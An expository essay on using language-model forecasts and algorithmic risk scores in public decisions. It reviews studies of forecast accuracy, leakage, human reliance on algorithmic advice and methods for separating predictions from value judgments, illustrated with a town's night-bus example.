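In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to predict 476 effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. They had it simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and human forecasters did no better.

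A high correlation means that the model was good at telling larger effects from smaller ones, not that it predicted their sizes accurately. If three plans would gain 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a program predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is four times the actual gain. A later analysis by the same group found that the model's predictions systematically overestimated the effects. Such a program could help a council choose between three posters, but it might badly mislead the council about whether any of them is worth printing.

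Other researchers have tried training models for the task. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies the model hadn't seen, the extra training made its predictions match the distribution of people's answers 26% better. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review of this work, reports that models can also predict the results of economic field experiments, but with blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms.

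Vivalt (2026) ran a test closer to what the council needs in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Economists often publish a plan of their study before they collect the data. Vivalt gave language models these plans, asked them to forecast the size of each effect, and compared the forecasts with the results in papers that came out in 2026. Most of the studies were randomised trials, but two concerned public policies that nobody had randomised: bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits.

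The table shows the average squared error on 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onwards. Errors are in standard deviations, which lets us compare outcomes as different as income and test scores.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Always predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
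| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Part of the remaining error comes from the trials themselves, which only estimate the true effect. Where it was possible to allow for this, Astra's error fell to about 0.015. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the reported result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Results were harder to predict where the models gave wider ranges, so a council could treat a wide range as a warning.

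These results are impressive, but the two simple rules in the table are easy to beat. A rule that always predicts the average effect in the other papers uses no information about the treatment. Vivalt also compares the models with a method that combines earlier studies of the same treatment. That method had a median error of 0.093 standard deviations in an older collection of development programmes, while Astra's was 0.053, but on different studies. Neither comparison shows how experts would have done on the same questions.

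An error of 0.053 can also matter a great deal. In the government units' nudge trials, 17.2% of people did what the organisers wanted without a nudge. For an outcome that common, the standard deviation is

√(0.172 × 0.828) ≈ 0.38,

so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points. The average nudge gained only 1.4. The model may make smaller errors on small effects, but a typical error of this size would be enough to make a useless nudge look good.

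The studies in the test may also have been easier to predict than most. Of the 14,103 initial questions, only 1,459 were kept, mainly because the papers often didn't report a matching result. Models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions, so a council's two-page plan may be harder to forecast than a trial that economists have described in fifty pages.

### Answers in the training data

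A program that does well on old questions may have already seen the answers. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which can include the paper that reports an experiment, a news story about it or a blog post by one of its authors. This is called *leakage*, and it means that a test of prediction partly measures memory. A model that has memorized how five old bus schemes turned out would score well on them, but that score wouldn't show how well it can predict the results of a new scheme.

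Testers can reduce the risk of leakage by using only results that came out after a model's training data ends. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of experiments that nobody had published or posted by then, which suggests that leakage didn't explain its success. But a later publication date doesn't always rule out leakage, because researchers often present findings at conferences months before a paper appears.

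Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures and excluded the studies that had any. The models had no access to the web and had to report any results they remembered. They reported remembering none of the studies in the test but some of the excluded ones, so the question was useful. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had predicted best, since leakage would make some predictions unusually accurate. Even with up to half of the sample removed, the models still beat the average effect in the remaining papers. These checks don't completely rule out leakage, but they make it unlikely to explain the whole result.

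Live tournaments largely avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, but they have other weaknesses. Bots could copy good human forecasters, so Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them. Also, if 173 equally good bots enter a contest, some will do very well by luck, just as the best of a hundred rules for taxi vouchers would look better on old files than it really was. Metaculus therefore chose its team of bots using one set of questions and compared the team with the professionals on another.

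### The forecast for the option nobody chose

Even a perfect tournament score wouldn't show how well a program can evaluate plans. A tournament question such as how many cars Tesla will deliver can be scored whatever a forecaster's client decides. A forecast about a plan is usually a *conditional forecast*, which predicts what will happen if somebody chooses a given option. For example, the staff might forecast 650 riders if the council runs the night bus and 40 road injuries if it doesn't. The council can't do both, so one forecast will never get a score.

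Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most events, and it should help a bot predict what will happen if the council does nothing. But a plan is an attempt to change the status quo, and a bot could do very well in tournaments and still predict poorly what such an attempt would lead to.

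Scoring only the forecasts for options that people choose can miss forecasts that were too low. If an adviser predicts too few riders for a proposed bus, the bus may never run, and the forecast can't be checked. After ten years, an adviser who always predicts 200 riders too few may therefore have hardly any recorded errors, while one who always predicts 200 too many has many.

The studies of railways and roads have the same gap. All 210 projects in them went ahead, so the studies can't show how often a forecast that was too low stopped a good project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that this happens, because honest proposals lose out to exaggerated ones.

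A conditional forecast can even be right every time anyone checks it and still mislead the council. Suppose that half of all towns would get 800 riders and half would get 400, and that councils have a fair idea of which kind of town they run. They approve the bus in 90% of the promising towns and 10% of the others. Among towns that approve a bus, average ridership is then

0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 400 = 760.

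A program that predicts 760 riders "if the council approves the bus" will be right on average, even though the average would be 600 if every town had to run a bus. The prediction is higher because approval is a sign of demand, which is legitimate to use in a forecast. But a hesitant council that approves the bus because of the 760 figure has misread it, since its vote won't create demand. Prediction markets on the consequences of a decision can have the same problem.

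Experiments avoid these difficulties because chance decides who gets which option. That is why Vivalt could score forecasts of effects, and why people can do the same on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results. Its projects have covered the effects of an extra year of preschool and of laws that make adult websites check visitors' ages.

But most experiments test something smaller than a town's transport policy. Suppose a government chose 30 of 60 towns by lot to get night buses, and collected forecasts for all 60 beforehand. It could then check the ridership forecasts for those 30 towns, encouraging or not, and any forecast of the average effect on injuries. Our council has only one town and one vote, so it would have to rely on a forecaster's record elsewhere and assume that the forecaster will do about as well here.

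## Do people who decide treat a program's predictions as facts?

If councillors treated a forecast of 650 riders as a fact, they would make no allowance for error and have no reason to ask where the number came from. Most experiments on this question measure how much people change their own estimates after seeing a program's. But a forecast can also change how much people care about what it predicts, even if they allow for its errors.

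### Risk scores and priorities

Governments that give officials a risk score usually assume that it will improve the officials' predictions without changing their priorities. For example, a judge would better predict whether a defendant will miss court, but would weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty as before. Green and Chen (2021) tested this assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

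It is hard to test whether people who decide treat a program's predictions as facts. In two earlier experiments, one with 83 law students and one with 340 judges, risk scores changed the sentences that people chose in simulated cases. But when someone sees a high score and chooses a longer sentence, we can't tell from her choice whether she raised her estimate of the risk or started to care more about risk.

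Green and Chen therefore needed to know both how risky people thought each case was and what they decided. They couldn't ask everyone for both, because asking about risk might make people think more about it. Instead they divided 2,140 American adults, who took part online in 2020, into separate groups. About half worked on bail cases and the rest on applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, some people saw a program's estimate of the risk, such as 30%, and others didn't. About a quarter of the participants estimated the risk themselves, while the others decided whether to jail the defendant or refuse the loan. The program never recommended a decision, and the instructions described aims besides avoiding risk.

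Green and Chen then matched each decision with the average estimate that the predicting group gave for the same applicant. If the scores had changed only people's predictions, applicants with the same perceived risk would have been equally likely to be refused whether or not the person deciding saw a score.

In the loan cases, the score lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made people's predictions more accurate. The lower perceived risk should have led to far fewer refusals, but the refusal rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of refusal without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. In a simulation where the score changed only people's predictions, the refusal rate fell to 14.9%.

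In the bail cases, people responded more strongly to differences in perceived risk when they had a score. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of jail by 1.82 without a score and by 2.39 with one. Defendants with a perceived risk of 30% became less likely to go to jail, and those with a perceived risk of 60% became more likely to. The change in priorities reduced detention overall, but it helped white defendants more than Black defendants, and in the simulations it widened the gap between their detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

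Participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk, but they didn't seem to notice the change. Afterwards, they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

Of the experiments on advice from programs, this one matters most for evaluating plans. A council can let a program make the predictions and keep the value judgments for itself only if the predictions don't influence those judgments. Suppose the program forecasts the night bus's takings but not how many nurses will get home. If reading the forecast makes the councillors care more about takings, the program has affected their value judgment without anyone intending it. Checking the forecast's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the forecast could be perfectly accurate.

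The loan result has another possible explanation. The people making predictions could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score that was missing for the people making decisions. If the people making decisions mostly ignored the score, they would have gone on thinking that the applicants were fairly risky, and refusals would have stayed near 22% without any change in priorities. They can't have ignored it completely, because their decisions followed the changes in predictions to some extent. The explanation is less convincing for the bail cases, where the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1% when people saw scores.

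The participants also weren't judges or loan officers, and their answers didn't send anyone to jail. Green and Chen point out that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases as other people, so a similar effect among officials is plausible but not established.

### Favouring programs and abandoning them

Researchers on advice commonly ask people for an estimate, give them someone else's, and then let them revise their own. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this method to compare advice from programs with advice from people. They calculated the *weight on advice*, which is

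(second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

For example, a councillor who expects 500 riders, hears a forecast of 700 and settles on 590 has given the forecast a weight of 90/200, or 0.45. A weight of 0 means ignoring the forecast, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

In one of the experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weighting of 0.45, and those who thought it came from earlier participants gave it 0.30. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only averaged the earlier participants' guesses. People also favoured the algorithm when they forecast how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result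 of the attraction experiment, and those researchers predicted the opposite.

The researchers may have been thinking of work like *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its experiments, participants chose whether to tie their earnings to a program's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the program make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in a program faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

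The two findings are compatible because the participants had seen different things. Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who hadn't watched the program also chose it more often than human judgment. People generally seem to favour a program until they see it go wrong. But in Dijkstra's experiments on logic problems, people still preferred the program's advice after seeing it make errors.

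People favoured the algorithm less when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, perhaps because they were overconfident rather than suspicious of algorithms.

A council that votes only once about a night bus has probably never seen the program make a mistake about its own town. The transport office that hands out taxi vouchers every week is more likely to see mistakes, and it might stop using a useful program after one obvious mistake.

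Logg and colleagues' participants favoured the algorithm but didn't treat its answer as a fact. On average, they moved their estimates less than halfway towards that answer, although it was almost exactly right. The best weight for advice from one randomly chosen person is usually about 0.5, and this advice deserved more because it combined the guesses of 415 people. In another of the experiments, professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

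### Ranges and trust

The council's staff could add a range to a forecast to remind councillors that it is uncertain. Experts are often reluctant to do this because they expect people to trust them less, and earlier research gave them some grounds for worry. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

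Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

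Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. The sentence lowered it by 0.55, although it gave readers less information. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who had produced the number, while a range had almost no effect on that trust. In the experiment about immigration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

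Van der Bles and colleagues then tested this in a real article about unemployment on the BBC News website. The 1,531 participants read that the unemployment rate had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but they didn't trust it detectably less. The word "estimated" made no detectable difference by itself, so readers of a plan may consider "an estimated 650 riders" as certain as "650 riders".

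A larger survey experiment, with 10,519 people, gave similar results for COVID-19 statistics. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that giving a range might slightly lower trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

This is encouraging for staff who want to be candid, but all these figures were about the present or the past. People distinguish between not knowing how many are unemployed today and not knowing what will happen next year, so they may react differently to a range around a forecast.

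Readers may also trust a number given with a range without using the range. In one of the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, and found no significant difference in how uncertain people thought the number was. If people read forecasts the same way, a councillor may react to "between 600 and 700 riders" much as she would to "between 380 and 1,250", although only the wider range includes a disastrous result. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers had too little context to tell whether a range was wide. The staff could add context by saying that the bus needs 650 riders to break even.

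People should sometimes trust a number less after seeing its range. Another experiment used an official estimate that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The fall might have been much smaller than the estimate, yet readers who saw the range trusted the estimate about as much as readers who didn't.

### Officials at work

Unlike most of these participants, officials usually have information about a case that the program lacks. Do they still follow its predictions?

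In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues studied admissions officers at a selective American university. In the 2022 admissions round, the officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models that were similarly accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the applicants, on average about two points apart. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Neither model was known to be worse, so this avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing some applicants' worst scores.

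If the officers had treated the scores as facts about the applicants, a higher score should have noticeably improved an applicant's chance of admission. When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing the higher score raised that chance by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be random variation. Larger disagreements didn't consistently produce larger effects either.

The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a rise of 0.42 percentage points would mean about a tenth more admissions. The margin of error allows for a rise of up to about one point, which would be a quarter more. The scores therefore probably didn't have a large influence, but they may have had a modest one. Every application carried a score, so the experiment also couldn't show whether having scores at all changed what the officers cared about, which is the effect Green and Chen looked for.

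The officers had good reason not to depend on the scores. They could read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the scores to help them decide which applications needed attention, not as a cut-off. Green and Chen's participants had only seven facts about each person besides the score. Most councillors are more like those participants when they judge ridership, because they have little information about it besides the program's prediction. The hospital manager is more like an admissions officer when she judges how many nurses need a way home, because she knows her own staff.

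Judges also sometimes overrule their programs. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool that Wang and colleagues criticised for leading to too many detentions. The judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Some disagreement is expected because the tool scores only the risks that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

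Several other field studies that Lee and colleagues summarise point to a limited and uneven influence:

- In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that felony defendants with higher risk scores got longer sentences because of them, and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less as time went on. The expected gains in public safety didn't appear.
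- In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen calls about child welfare decide which families to investigate. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the rates for Black and white children was 9% with the workers' decisions and would have been 20% with the program alone.
- De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

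These workers seem to have used their own knowledge to correct the program. People can't always do this. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Human discretion can also make things worse. When Kentucky's bail program recommended leniency, judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

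Officials may also use a score to justify what they already want to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, describes judges in pretrial hearings who, under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports jail is presenting her own value judgment as if it followed from the program's output, much as Rittel's planner did with the 58% of people who wanted a freeway. A more accurate score or a range wouldn't help, because the problem isn't that she believes the score too readily.

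### Advice from language models

The programs in these studies mostly produced a single score or estimate. A language model can also give reasons for its estimate in fluent prose and summarize someone else's analysis.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people are less likely to evaluate what they read when a language model gives them one confident answer. They may feel that they know something without having compared sources and decided which to believe, as they would have to do with a search engine's list of documents. The researchers call this condition *epistemia*.

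Part of their case is that language models only continue patterns in text, so a correct answer is a kind of coincidence. That is hard to reconcile with how accurately recent models have forecast the results of unpublished experiments. But their point about readers doesn't depend on this claim. A councillor who accepts an accurate answer without evaluating it won't notice when the next one is wrong.

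Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it on people making decisions. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites some related evidence. A 2025 survey of knowledge workers, by a different Lee and colleagues, found associations between people's confidence in generative AI and how much critical thinking they reported. Hill notes that such a survey can't show that AI causes people to think less. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined the results of many experiments and found that people working with AI did no better on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The effect varied between tasks, so this doesn't settle whether a council would do better with a chatbot's help.

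Hill describes how important assumptions and doubts can disappear between an analysis and a decision even though nobody makes an obvious mistake. He calls this *qualification attrition*. In his example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation.

Suppose the staff's analysis of the night bus gives a forecast of 700 riders a night, a range from 380 to 1,250, and a warning that the town has no university. A language model might fairly shorten this to "Comparable towns suggest about 700 riders a night". The finance officer then enters $1,400 a night as income in the draft budget. The councillors who vote on the budget may be able to allow for uncertainty, but the draft doesn't show them that this figure is less certain than last year's takings.

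The warning about the university can appear in a one-page summary or be buried in a hundred-page report, so Hill doesn't think length is the main problem. People lost caveats in this way long before language models existed, but Hill suggests that the models could make the problem worse by producing more intermediate documents, faster, each of which looks complete. He offers this as a theory and has no data on how often it happens. A study could test it by giving some councillors the original analysis and others the last document in such a chain, then asking both groups what would have to be true for the forecast to hold.

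## How can decision support keep facts, predictions and values apart?

By the time a council votes, a forecast may have lost its range and assumptions and look like a recorded figure. Researchers and governments have devised several procedures to prevent this, but they all require time or money and have other drawbacks.

### Scoring every premise

In Mann's method, each participant rates every premise of an argument from −1 to +1, so the prediction gets its own rating. The participant also rates how well the inference suits the case and assigns the goals weights that add up to 1. In one version, Mann multiplies the ratings and the goal's weight together.

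Suppose a councillor is considering the argument that the night bus will get the nurses home. She gives 0.6 to the prediction, 0.9 to the goal, 0.8 to the condition that the hospital keeps its night shift and 1 to the inference. The goal has a weight of 0.5. For her, the argument weighs

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.216.

If she treats a program's forecast as a fact, she will enter 1 for the prediction, and the argument will weigh 0.36.

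That difference can reverse her overall judgment. Suppose she also thinks the bus will disturb people's sleep and cost taxi drivers money. She gives −0.7 to the claim that residents will sleep as well as before, 0.9 to the goal of letting them sleep, and a weight of 0.3 to that goal. The product is −0.189. For the taxi drivers' incomes, the corresponding numbers are −0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and their product is −0.06. Her total is −0.033 if she rates the prediction about the nurses at 0.6, and +0.111 if she takes it as certain.

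Multiplying the ratings causes odd results. If she thinks of a second condition and rates it 0.8, the argument for the bus drops from 0.216 to 0.173, whereas a councillor who never thought of that condition in effect treats it as certain. Two negative ratings also make a positive. Someone who doubts that the bus will attract drunks (−0.5) and would dislike it if it did (−0.8) gets +0.4, as if this were a reason to run the bus. Mann noticed this and thought such participants should say separately whether the argument counts for the plan, against it or not at all. He also offered a version that uses only the lowest rating, which gives the argument for the bus a weight of 0.3, or 0.4 if the prediction is certain.

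The method also takes a lot of work. With 20 arguments, each participant has to supply 80 ratings and 20 weights. Before that, a planning office has to collect everyone's comments, put them into standard form and enter each argument only once.

Mann warned against treating the total as a decision, partly because adding up arguments assumes that their effects can be summed like costs and benefits. He also warned against averaging the totals. A council split evenly between +0.5 and −0.5 has the same average as one where nobody has an opinion. He thought the separate ratings were more useful. If the treasurer and the hospital manager disagree about the prediction, the council can pay for a survey of likely riders, which wouldn't help with a disagreement about the weights. And if a councillor votes for the bus despite a strongly negative total, someone will probably ask why. These uses seem to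 be the best reason to adopt the method, and they don't depend on the multiplication.

### Which ratings could a program supply?

Mann would let a program store the contributions and combine their premises into arguments that nobody has made yet. He insisted that the program should not rate plausibility or set weights itself. It could simulate a participant's judgment only after she had supplied her own scores, for instance to show her how much a new argument might change her total.

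*The necessity of information technology assistance* gives further reasons for this limit. Anyone who claims to decide on behalf of other people has to show that the decision follows from how those people would have judged the plan. To build that into a program, the designers need either a detailed account from each participant or a theory of the common good that somebody has the power to impose. People also change their minds as they listen to each other, so the program would have to keep up with the discussion.

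The doubt that a program could keep up with a debate is weaker for the systems of 2026. A language model can process a long debate full of contradictions and revise its guesses about each participant's ratings after every meeting. The council could test those guesses against the ratings that participants then give. But a correct guess about how a resident would rate her sleep doesn't give the program permission to vote on her behalf. This reason for keeping the weights with people holds however capable the program is.

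Mann's limit now looks too strict for predictions. The best programs roughly match professional forecasters in tournaments, and few councillors know much about bus ridership. The staff could print the program's probability beside the premise and ask participants to explain any large disagreement with it. They shouldn't enter the probability as a rating, because zero on Mann's scale means "don't know", while a probability of 50% can express a well-founded belief, as it does for a coin toss.

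Even record-keeping involves judgment, because somebody has to decide which comments make the same point. If a model merges "The bus will be noisy" with "My daughter has epilepsy and has to sleep", the council will see one argument about noise and miss a reason to give noise a high weight. *The necessity of information technology assistance* acknowledges that even sorting and translating comments may go beyond record-keeping. Mann's procedure keeps every comment in its original words, so their writers could check the condensed version and object.

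### Ranges and switching values

Manski has spent years criticising exact forecasts that rest on weak support, which he calls *incredible certitude*. Manski lists several practices that produce it, and the night bus could suffer from most of them:

- *Wishful extrapolation* means carrying results over with assumptions that nobody can defend, such as that a town without a university will have as many riders as a university town.
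- *Dueling certitudes* are exact predictions that contradict each other because they start from different assumptions. The bus company might promise 820 riders while the taxi firms promise 450.
- *Conflating science and advocacy* means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion already decided on.
- *Conventional certitude* is a prediction that people generally accept as true, although it may not be. The council's break-even figure of 650 is an example.

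Manski proposes reporting the range that the data and credible assumptions support instead of an exact figure. Accepting a Frontiers of Knowledge award, Manski (2026) said that even a large sample doesn't make a precise prediction of a policy's effects credible when data and knowledge are weak. He attributes the habit of giving exact figures partly to incentives, since researchers gain from strong findings and the public wants simple answers. *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (Jessica, 2022), by a speaker at a session of the US President's science advisers, takes up his criticism and describes conventional certitude as pervasive in government.

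Scientists often defend exact figures by arguing that when several hypotheses fit the data, a researcher should choose one, preferably the simplest. The economist Milton Friedman accepted that this choice was partly arbitrary. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why a researcher has to choose, when she could report what each plausible hypothesis predicts. Manski also knows of no good reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

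According to Manski, false certainty also keeps planners from seeing the value of learning more. A council that is sure of 700 riders has no reason to pay for an eight-weekend pilot.

But the council can't decide how to vote from a range of 380 to 1,250 riders alone. Analysts can also report how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which its departments must follow when they propose significant spending, calls this figure a *switching value* and tells analysts to calculate it at least for the option they prefer. With a forecast of 700 riders and a break-even point of 650, the bus loses money if ridership is more than about 7% below the forecast.

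Analysts can also calculate a switching value for a benefit that has no price. With 600 riders, the bus loses $100 a night. If it takes 20 nurses home and nothing else about it matters, it is worth running as long as each nurse's trip is worth at least $5 more than her fare. This keeps the prediction separate from the value judgment, because the staff predict how many nurses will ride and the council judges whether each trip is worth the extra $5. The UK government tells analysts to use past evidence to explain whether such a value is likely. Evidence of what nurses pay for taxis would help, but it can't establish how much the town ought to spend on getting them home.

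The British guidance also requires analysts to correct for *optimism bias*, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, preferably by using their own organisation's past errors. If the council's earlier bus services attracted on average 10% fewer riders than forecast, its staff would reduce the forecast of 700 to 630, which is below break-even. Because the correction is explicit, a councillor can see the forecast before and after it.

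### Recording and auditing the assumptions

A range or a switching value still depends on assumptions. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), British guidance on the quality of official analysis, recommends an *assumptions log*, in which analysts record each assumption's effect and reliability, who made it, when and why, and who approved it.

An entry for the night bus might read: "We assume that towns with universities are a good guide to ours. Using only the two towns without universities would lower the forecast from 700 to 415. Reliability: low. The transport planner made this assumption in March, and the transport committee approved it." Someone can then ask the committee about the assumption. Such a log would also have exposed the squared-error default in the forecasting program, if the staff had opened the settings menu.

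Departments must follow the recommendation to keep the log or explain why they haven't. A stricter rule is that analysts can't formally check their own work. The Government Analysis Function also says departments should publish a list of their most important models every year. They may leave a model out if people might change their behaviour on learning about it. This exception is reasonable because forecasts can change what they predict, but a department could also use it to hide an embarrassing model.

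Nobody can write a full log for a model whose workings they can't see. For such models, including most AI, the guidance puts more weight on careful design, expert checks of the outputs, and tests of whether performance declines over time. These checks work best when results arrive regularly, as they do for a program that predicts tomorrow's hospital admissions. Experts have little to check a forecast against if it is for a bus service that has never run. Official guidance is still developing, and the British guidance on evaluating policies now covers the responsible use of AI, according to the Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

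Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues proposed a more sceptical check, *sensitivity auditing*, in *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013). The title comes from an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to put off a young man who wants to get married. They worried that mathematics could intimidate people in the same way. Reviewers examine how people produced and used a model as well as its equations. They look for unstated assumptions, ask whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and ask whether the model addresses the right question. A careful ridership forecast fails this last test if the council wanted to know about nurses.

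The auditors also vary many assumptions at once. Suppose a spreadsheet predicts 700 riders by multiplying three estimates. If any one estimate is 5% lower, the forecast is 665, and the bus still pays for itself. If all three are 5% lower, the forecast is about 600, and the bus no longer covers its costs. An analyst who changes one estimate at a time would wrongly conclude that the result was safe.

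Such an audit needs experts who didn't build the model, and a small town may not be able to afford them. There is also no agreed standard for passing the audit. Every model contains questionable assumptions, so people who dislike a forecast can always find grounds to reject it. But people who reject a forecast still rely on one of their own, perhaps that nobody will ride the bus, and the auditors should examine that one just as closely.

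### Plans that cope with many futures

All of these procedures try to improve the forecast or the way people read it. Another approach is to choose a plan that depends less on the forecast being right. The RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out this approach, now called *robust decision making*. Analysts run each plan through a model many times, often thousands, with different assumptions about the future. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then try to change it so that it fails less often. They don't have to agree first on how likely each future is.

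Suppose the council can run the full bus service for $1,300 a night or a minibus service for $900 that carries up to 450 people. The fare is $2 either way.

| Plan | 400 want to ride | 600 want to ride | 900 want to ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Loses $500 | Loses $100 | Gains $500 |
| Minibuses | Lose $100 | Break even, leave 150 behind | Break even, leave 450 behind |
| Minibuses first, then the full service if too many people are left behind | Loses $100 | Loses $100 | Gains $500 |

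If the council wants to lose no more than $200 a night and avoid leaving people behind for long, only the third plan is acceptable in all three futures. The council doesn't need to know which future is most likely, because it will learn in the first few weeks how many people want to ride. Adjustable plans often do well in this kind of analysis.

The $200 limit is a value judgment, and the council can make it openly. The list of futures is harder to agree on. If only 200 people want to ride, the minibuses lose $500 a night, and no version of the service is acceptable. The council would never run a bus if the service had to be acceptable in every imaginable future, so someone has to decide whether this one is plausible enough to include. That decision brings back some of the judgment about likelihood that the method was supposed to avoid.

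The method is most useful when nobody can justify a probability, which is how the UK government sees long-run climate change. The government requires analysts to consider plans that last until 2040 or later under both two and four degrees of warming, at a minimum, without assigning a probability to either. Analysts can then see when a plan, such as a sea wall that works only under two degrees, depends on warming staying near the lower level.

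### Voting on values and betting on predictions

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a much more radical separation, which he calls *futarchy*. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), he suggests that elected representatives should define a measure of how well the country is doing, and that betting markets should predict which policies would raise it. A policy would become law if the markets clearly predicted that it would raise this measure.

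A council could try this on a small scale. First it votes on a score out of 100 that combines the nurses' journeys, residents' sleep and the cost to taxpayers. The organisers then open two markets. A contract in the first pays $1 for each point the town scores after a year if the bus runs. A contract in the second pays at the same rate if the bus doesn't run. If contracts trade at $58 in the first market and $52 in the second, the traders seem to think the bus would add six points.

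If the council approves the bus, nobody will observe the town's score without it, so the organisers can't work out what the contracts in the second market should pay. They cancel those trades and return the money. This also lets people bet on what the bus would achieve without betting on whether the council will approve it.

Critics find a distortion here, because a council's decision can be a sign of other things, as when towns approve a night bus because they expect high demand. In a betting market, this can even make a harmful plan look good. Suppose the local economy is equally likely to do well or badly, and the councillors have a better idea than the traders of which it will be. Without the bus, the town will score 70 in a good year and 40 in a bad one. The bus would lower either score by two points. The council approves the bus in 90% of good years and 10% of bad ones. A contract that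 pays if the bus runs is then worth

0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 38 = $65,

and a contract that pays if it doesn't is worth

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 40 = $43.

The bus seems to add 22 points when it actually takes away two, although both prices are accurate conditional forecasts.

Hanson replies that the distortion comes mainly from what the decision-makers know and the traders don't, so it should shrink if the decision-makers can trade too. That seems right for this example, but a council can't always be sure it has revealed everything that will influence its vote.

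A lottery would be a more reliable solution. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that a market can reward honest predictions if every option has some chance of being chosen and the payments account for that chance. If the council picks the less popular option 5% of the time, bets on that option have to count 20 times as much when it is chosen. Off-policy evaluation would give the same weight to a case with a 5% chance. But the council would sometimes have to carry out a plan it expects to be worse. Many people might accept that for taxi vouchers, but few would for closing a hospital.

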